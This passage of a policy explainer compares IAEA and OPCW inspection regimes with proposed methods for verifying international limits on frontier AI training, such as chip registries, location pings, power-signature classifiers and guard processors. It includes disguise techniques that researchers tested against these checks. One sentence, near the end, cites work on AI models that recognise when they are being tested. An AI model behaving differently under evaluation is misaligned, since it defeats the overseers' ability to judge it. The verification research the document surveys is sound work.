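2. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings, looking for such things as a pipe that bypasses a measuring point. They also decide where to put cameras and seals.
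3. The operator records everything that enters, leaves or changes form, and the state passes these accounts to Vienna. About once a year the operator measures all the material on hand.
4. Inspectors check the books, count and weigh containers, measure their radiation, and send a few samples to the IAEA's laboratories.
5. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".
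6. Analysts combine the results with satellite images, trade data and scientific publications, and once a year the agency draws a conclusion about the state.

Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists the IAEA's 2025 safeguards workload as nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, almost 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals and over 2,800 satellite images.

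Inspectors rarely need to check every container. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a government has replaced four of them with dummies. An inspector who measures 87 cans chosen at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. If the government had replaced only one can, the inspector would need to measure 180 for the same chance.

### How much material matters, and how soon

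The IAEA's aim is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", in the wording that NTI, an American non-profit organisation working on nuclear security, quotes in its tutorial. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The deadlines for detection depend on how long the material would take to convert, from weeks for separated plutonium to as much as a year for uranium that still needs enriching. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction.)

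| Material | Significant quantity | Usual deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Some experts think these amounts are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about 1 kg, and that the IAEA should cut its figures to an eighth. The agency has kept its original figures, and inspectors already struggle to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in a large plant.

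### What accounting can detect

Inspectors balance a plant's books with one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 120 kg left. If the operator measures 118 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off.

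Measurement error matters most in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, because there are no discrete items to count. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's benchmark for accuracy at such plants is about 1%. If that is the standard deviation of the yearly balance, the uncertainty for 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

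Inspectors then have to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should react only when more than 132 kg (1.645 standard deviations) seems to be missing. A real loss would have to be twice that, 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, to trigger an alarm 95% of the time. The theft of a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

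Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, did the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and also found that a loss would have to exceed 30 significant quantities.

More frequent accounting makes sudden losses easier to detect. If the operator balanced its material accounts monthly and the error stayed at 1% of the material processed, inspectors could reliably detect about 22 kg missing in one month. But a thief could still take a little each month, and the operator would have to estimate what was in the tanks while the plant was running.

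An accident at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant showed how much plutonium can go astray. A pipe broke, and dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, leaked into a sealed concrete cell. The leak had probably gone on for months before the operator found it in April 2005. The plutonium never left the building.

### Seals, cameras and swabs

Other safeguards fill the gap by monitoring the routes out of a plant. Cameras cover the doors and storage areas, detectors on pipes and tanks track the flow of material, and the largest plants have inspectors present whenever they run. A thief would then have to hide the loss in the accounts and also get the plutonium past the detectors.

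A seal can reveal that a government has taken material from a container, although it cannot prevent the theft. Inspectors photograph the unique marks inside a metal seal before they attach it. They later compare the marks with the photograph to see whether anyone has opened or replaced the seal.

Environmental sampling can reveal activities that a state never declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for particles that can weigh less than a billionth of a gram. The isotopes in one particle can show the uranium's enrichment level, so particles at 90% would be hard to explain at a plant that has declared only reactor fuel at 5%.

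Together these measures make diversion much riskier than it appears from the accounting figures. It is hard to say how much riskier, because nobody can reliably calculate a single probability of detection for cameras, seals and swab samples combined.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s it secretly built equipment for enriching uranium and worked on a bomb design. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. The inspectors were entitled to check the declared reactor fuel but not to enter the neighbouring buildings. In November 1990 they visited again and found all the declared fuel in place.

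They were correct about the fuel, but by then Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from it, hoping to finish between two inspections. The 1991 war stopped the work.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 they photographed trucks hauling away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September the inspectors found documents on the bomb programme and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

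The IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors stronger powers in ordinary conditions. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, its production of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if already on the site, and can ask to take swabs elsewhere. States can shield commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer.

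The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not brought one into force by 2025. Even where it is in force, inspectors cannot search a whole country. They need a lead, such as a satellite image, a suspicious import or a tip from an intelligence agency.

### What the annual conclusion means

The strength of the IAEA's annual conclusion depends on how much access a state has given:

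- If a state has the Additional Protocol in force and the agency has finished a full evaluation, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* puts the number of such states at 75 for 2025.
- Another 63 states have the protocol, but the evaluation is still going on. For states in this position, the IAEA normally draws a conclusion only about the material they have declared.
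- States without the protocol also get a conclusion about declared material only.
- Some states with little or no nuclear material still use an outdated simplified agreement. The agency draws no conclusion about them, because that agreement gives it too little information and access.

The IAEA's strongest conclusion, called the "broader conclusion", means only that the agency looked thoroughly and found no sign of diversion or secret work. A state can lack this conclusion without being under suspicion. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some material, but the inspectors found no sign of a weapons programme.

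### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006, and again under its 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. From 2019 onwards, this access let IAEA inspectors take samples that helped to expose nuclear work more than 15 years old. Samples from three places that Iran had never declared contained man-made uranium particles. In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that two of these places, Varamin and Turquzabad, and another site, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

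Inspectors then lost access in stages. The table draws on the IAEA's June 2026 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*.

| From | What inspectors lost | What they could no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Additional Protocol visits, centrifuge workshops, early design information | Whether Iran had undeclared sites, and how many centrifuges it had |
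| June 2025 | The facilities that Israel and the United States bombed | Where the enriched uranium was, and how much remained |
| February 2026 | All other declared facilities except the Bushehr power station | Whether the material at those facilities was still there |

Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

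Inspectors should normally check Iran's highly enriched uranium every month (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*), but by December 2026 they had not seen it for almost 18 months.

The IAEA has reported that it cannot tell whether Iran diverted this uranium, which is a weaker statement than a finding of diversion. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. As it had warned, it drew no conclusion for 2025 about the material at several of Iran's facilities.

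Satellite images have not replaced inspectors. In early 2026 they showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Analysts could not tell from the images whether workers were clearing rubble or removing uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. Without access, the agency could not confirm the purpose of the activity, the Associated Press reported.

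Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never entered. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

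Access partly recovered for a time. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and the IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. Iran then ended the agreement on the day the Board adopted another resolution against the country. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026.

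In June, after Washington and Tehran signed an interim accord, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) also reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out such visits. In November, Grossi told the Board that the agency had inspected only Bushehr in Iran in the previous quarter.

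Iran argues that it cannot give safe access to bombed buildings or resume normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its data confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). In September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

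Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but its fear of doing so is understandable, because an exact record of where a country keeps its uranium would also help someone choose targets. Inspectors depend on governments believing that declaring a site will not make an attack on it more likely, which is harder to believe after 2025.

### Chemical plants and trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons for all of them, so the United States and Russia accept the same rules as Belgium. Inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States finished last, in July 2023.

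The harder job is making sure ordinary chemical companies do not help produce new weapons. A country cannot ban every ingredient, because some have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The convention therefore sorts chemicals by risk. The most dangerous group, which includes sarin and mustard gas, has almost no peaceful uses, and a party may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. The table shows the main rules for commercial plants.

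| Group | Example | Yearly amount a plant must declare | Notice of inspection | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and for making mustard gas | Over 1 tonne for most | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Over 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Over 200 tonnes for most | 120 hours | 24 hours |

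Companies report to their government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. During an inspection, the company briefs the inspectors, who then tour the plant and check that its equipment and records match the declaration. They also look for signs of the most dangerous group of chemicals.

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. About 170 were at the more than 4,000 plants in the last row of the table. At that rate, inspectors would visit a typical plant about once every 25 years. Engineers can also reconfigure some modern plants quickly, so an inspection may reveal little about what a plant could make a month later.

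Chemical companies worried that inspectors would steal their recipes. Industry associations helped to design the rules, and governments held trial inspections in working plants before they finished the treaty. The result was "managed access", in which the plant hides what inspectors do not need to see but must still help them to check compliance. In a sensitive inspection, the host can:

- remove confidential papers, cover equipment and control panels, and log off computers;
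- let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them;
- limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present.

Software can limit what chemical inspectors see. Inspectors run a sample through an instrument that compares it with a library of weapons-related chemicals and displays only the matches. They can learn that a tank contains a nerve agent without learning the formula of a new paint. AI developers guard their model weights at least as closely as chemical companies guard their formulas, but AI inspectors have no comparable list of what to look for.

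Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a state can reject individual inspectors in advance. The United States gave itself further protections that the convention does not allow. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate made ratification conditional on no samples leaving the country for analysis. Other governments can now cite these exceptions if they want their own.

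### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspectors visit only declared sites. For secret ones, the convention has the "challenge inspection". Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse:

1. The accusing state names the place and explains its suspicion.
2. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive.
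3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival.
4. Inspectors watch vehicles leaving while the two sides negotiate access. They must get inside, under managed access if necessary, no later than 108 hours after arrival.
5. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect, unless the accused state agrees to more.

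No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. An accuser might have to reveal what its spies know. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it, even if it had cleaned a small laboratory while they waited outside. It could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military bases. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and invited the OPCW to take samples in England, but did not ask it to inspect Russian laboratories.

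The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, though there is no good way to measure this. The longer states go without requesting one, the more hostile the first request will look. The IAEA has a similar power, the special inspection, and has hardly used it since North Korea refused one in 1993.

Syria shows what can go wrong without such a search. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and Bashar al-Assad's government declared 27 facilities. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration for years, and investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. After Assad fell, the OPCW estimated in 2025 that Syria might have had more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons.

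### What inspection costs

| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | €171.4 million for verification in 2026, plus gifts | Roughly €80 million for the whole organisation |
| Inspectors | Roughly 300, with several hundred technical and support staff | More than 100, out of about 500 staff |
| Main work | Nuclear material and facilities | Industry inspections, leftover weapons, investigations of alleged use |

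The IAEA's verification budget works out to about €57,000 for each of its 3,000 field verifications, including the laboratories, equipment and analysts that support them. Difficult cases cost far more. In August 2025 the IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying the Additional Protocol and monitoring the nuclear deal in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which gifts covered €4.6 million.

These are small sums by military standards, and lack of money was not the main reason either inspectorate failed in Iraq, Syria or Iran. Experienced inspectors are harder to replace than money. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years' service, which keeps any country's nationals from holding a post for decades. The limit also forces out inspectors who know what a working nerve agent plant looks like, and new recruits have few chances to see one because states have destroyed their declared stockpiles.

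## Verifying rules on AI

No treaty yet limits how anyone may build or use frontier models. If governments agreed on limits, they might want to check five things:

- Possession of chips: who owns advanced AI chips, how many and where. This is closest to nuclear accounting, because an inspector can visit chips and count them.
- The size of a training run: how many operations a developer used. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing and for how long.
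- Tests before release: whether the developer ran the agreed tests, and whether it released the same model that it tested.
- Security of weights: who can reach the file and how it could leave the building. Inspectors can examine locks and networks, but they can't prove that nobody has already made a copy.
- Conditions of use: for example, whether a company keeps a model away from certain customers or tasks. Inspectors would have to monitor every running copy, which is impossible once the weights are public.

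*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA does. Inspectors first check that declared activity follows the rules, then look for undeclared activity, which could take place in a known data centre or a hidden one.

### Why most designs start with chips

Algorithms, training data and weights are files, which people can copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for starting verification with computing power instead. Large training runs use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, governments can restrict who gets chips, and regulators can count computing operations.

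Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record almost every new AI chip. This concentration may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

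### A limit of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty required inspection of every training run above 10^26 operations. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, spends much of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 40% of its top speed, a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) needs about 29,000 chips:

chips = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

The developer could also do the same run in other ways:

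| Arrangement | Chips in total | Chips at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days at one site | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Chips four times as fast | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 300 days instead of 100 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Ten sites instead of one | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| All three changes | 2,400 | 240 |

If inspectors watched only sites with more than 10,000 chips, they would catch the first arrangement and miss the other four. They would have to add up operations over time and across connected sites to catch all five.

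Splitting a training run between sites is inefficient because the sites must keep exchanging updates over slow links. But Ansari cites start-ups that have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training runs.

Electricity use falls less than the number of chips does, because newer chips draw more power each. The 29,000 chips would draw about 29 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt each. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), one rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. A rack holds 72 chips, so each chip accounts for about 3 kilowatts.

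### Registering and locating chips

A chip registry would give each chip a number at the factory and record every later sale and move. Registering new chips is fairly simple, but millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

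The run in the example needs only about one in 700 of the world's chips. A million missing chips of the same speed could support more than 30 such runs at once. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with measurement errors at large plants.

Chips are also diverted after sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. US officials have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

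A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. Timings from several servers can narrow down the area. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from an American think tank, found that the software would be feasible and fairly cheap. Ansari quotes its estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

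Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared this method, known as ping-based location verification, with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious cases.

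The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks on exported AI chips, by inspection, company declaration or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors it was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed several chip bills that lawmakers want to include in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

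Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, so owners might know when to move their chips. Random or short-notice visits would solve this. Even then, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore may be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for someone with ties to China.

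### Finding hidden data centres

Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, which draw about 10 MW. One automated classifier found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or hotel from above, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

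The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tries hard to conceal them, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

### Visiting data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked, in effect, how the United States and China could check on each other. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. They found that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments allowed it. The inspectors would count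 chips, install cameras and return to check that no chips had been removed.

There are few enough large data centres for inspectors to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably too low. The IAEA already carries out more field verifications than that each year. But counting the chips at a site reveals little about what they have been used to compute.

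### Rerunning part of the work

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors check a developer's records by repeating small parts of the computation. It would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the chips regularly save a copy of the unfinished weights and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes. The developer keeps the files but can no longer change them unnoticed.
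3. The inspectors choose some stretches of training at random.
4. The developer loads the saved weights and data for those stretches onto computers that both sides trust, and runs them again.
5. If the results match the next saved copies, the records are probably true. The inspectors then add up the declared work and check that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for random checks of records. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors test k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

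For example, a site that runs 100,000 of the chips described above for a year performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, so a run of 10^26 would be about 8% of the total. If the operator disguised that run with false records, inspectors who tested 40 records of equal size would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. They would have to test about 4,000 to have the same chance of catching a run of 10^24.

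These figures hold only if inspectors can recognise a false record when they test it. Two honest runs of the same training job do not give exactly the same numbers, because software and hardware affect the arithmetic. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between hashes therefore proves nothing. Inspectors could accept results within an expected range, but only if the range is too narrow to allow useful cheating.

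A developer could supply a cryptographic proof that its chips had done the declared computation, which anyone could check without rerunning the computation or seeing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation needed to produce such proofs as the main obstacle. Replaying saved stretches of the original computation takes much less, but gives only statistical assurance.

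### Monitoring networks and power

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, who could later ask the developer to produce the matching data. A secret run could still take place inside, but it would be hard to get the results out unnoticed. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

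Electricity use can show whether chips are training a model or running one for customers. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* explains that training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while customer demand for a finished model rises and falls. Each training step also includes calculations that running a model does not require, and these leave a pattern in a chip's power use.

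Two groups tested this in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They also devised 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught most of them even when it had not been trained on that kind, but its success rate was below 90% against five.

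About 3% of the work that wasn't training set off a false alarm. At a site with 100,000 chips doing only permitted work, that could mean 3,000 wrongly flagged chips at a time. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely.

The chip's owner also controls the software that reports the readings and could therefore falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a separate probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, running a model and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising the work and detected three of them at least 99% of the time. They detected the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule raised that to at least 98%.

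The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. If they slowed the 10^26 run by as much, the developer would need 40,000 to 94,000 chips to finish in 100 days. Even a disguise that works can require enough extra chips to make cheating easier to notice in other ways.

Scher and Thiergart had expected training to be hard to identify from power use if a government tried to hide it. These trials are encouraging, but the researchers devised the disguises themselves, and a government's engineers might find better ones. Gargiulo and Kulp also used only one chip and fairly small models, and their probe would need a guard. A meter for a whole site would be less intrusive, but it would mix the signal from one large run with those from many smaller jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this harder case.

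### Checks built into chips

Nvidia's H100 chip already has a secure mode that can certify which software is running without revealing the data. Ansari reports that this mode did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training. The chip can also count its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they are not secure enough to verify a treaty.

Engineers have proposed stronger versions. One is a meter that stops the chip when an allowance runs out, unless an authority renews its licence. Another is a separate guard processor in a sealed case, which would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip and erase its secret keys if someone broke in. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. But Scher and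 Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of guard processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

A state with its own chip laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips. Defeating it on thousands would be extremely expensive, so Ansari thinks the protection only needs to make tampering visible, as an IAEA seal does. A secret flaw added during design or manufacture is a more serious danger because it could affect every chip.

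If a chip's meter needs a new licence to keep the chip running, whoever issues the licences can disable the chip by withholding one. Many governments would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could switch off.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. If 200 people each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 87%. A government would reduce that chance by choosing loyal people and telling most of them very little. Treaty organisations would also need a way to protect whistleblowers and their families from their own state.

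Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of rules. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well these methods would work, but note that both are fairly simple and need no new technology. Both methods are also among the few that could reveal breaches that leave no trace in a data centre, such as a manager's order to skip a safety test.

### Combining the methods

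Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that using several would make up for weaknesses in any one. If two checks each missed 20% of breaches for unrelated reasons, only 4% would get past both.

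The reasons may well be related, though. A government that controls which rooms inspectors enter probably also controls which employees they meet.

The table combines the judgements of Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart with the results of the 2026 trials.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Needs access and many inspectors |
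| Satellites and intelligence | Usable now | Small sites are hard to find |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Depend on the loyalty of staff |
| Chip registry and location checks | Close to ready | Show where chips are, not what they do |
| Power and chip readings | Work in trials | Need protection from tampering |
| Network taps | At the design stage | Miss work whose results stay inside |
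| Partial rerunning | Needs research | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Secure meters and guard processors | Need research | Years to develop and spread |

Ansari points out that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. By the estimate above, secure meters would take five and a half to eight years to become common, and chip production may be less concentrated by then. Scher and Thiergart reply that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors need fewer sophisticated devices, for example, if a state lets them stay on site full-time.

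### Does AI have an equivalent of fissile material?

No state can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Supporters of compute-based rules hope that AI chips can play the same role, since they are also scarce, physical and difficult to make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by critics who reply that digital activity is much harder to detect.

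AI chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself, because they can be reused after each training run. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips have done as well as where they are. Training produces a set of model weights, which anyone with the file can copy for almost nothing.

The main difficulty is that the computing a dangerous model requires keeps falling. The IAEA could keep its plutonium threshold for decades because physics doesn't change. If the number of operations fell as fast as the computing costs that Ho and colleagues cited, a capability that now requires the 29,000 chips in the example would require about 9,200 after one year, 2,900 after two and 290 after four. After one year, the run would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably.

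Developers can also gain capability without a large training run:

- They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. A company could keep the large model to itself and release a small one that falls below the limit.
- They can improve an existing model with further training, typically for less than 1% of the original computing.
- They can let a finished model spend more time on each problem, which uses no training compute at all.

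The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further, arguing that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling computing in general.

Mueller's conclusion seems too strong for today's frontier models, which need thousands of specialised chips. It would be much more persuasive if developers could train such models on scattered consumer hardware. Hooker's objection is harder to answer, and supporters of verification have replied in several ways.

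### Lower limits, direct tests and controlled sites

Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals for numerical bans, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would also require monitoring of runs above 10^22 operations and clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen of the chips in the example could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days.

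A limit that low would affect many universities and ordinary companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates suggesting that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres have enough power for about 100 H100s. They think inspectors could still monitor known chips, at greater cost, but would struggle to find small hidden sites. It would therefore help to register chips early, while dangerous training still requires large, visible clusters.

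Inspectors could instead test the models directly, whatever their training compute. Scher and Thiergart describe how two governments that distrust each other might do this. The developer's model and the inspectors' test would run in a secure computing environment that accepts only software both sides have approved. A hash of the weights would show whether the developer later released the same model. But the method works only for models the developer declares. Rost (2026) adds in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models that recognise a test.

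Another option is for governments to gather AI chips into registered sites and restrict what each site could do. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the links between groups of chips. For example, the 128 chips in a group could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers but not the much larger flow of data that training across groups normally needs. Ansari doubts that this would work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips. As a last resort, inspectors could have a site switched off and check that it stayed off, which is much easier than interpreting what its chips are doing.

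Facility rules have a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a regime that depended on American-designed chips the same way.

Two other proposals address algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states could check compliance with limits on research, though it acknowledges that others could misuse the methods. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines that the United States and China agree in 2029 to make all AI research public. Other countries could then see new algorithms as they appeared and adjust the rules. Publication would also give every government and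 company the same algorithms, so the deal would depend even more on controlling chips.

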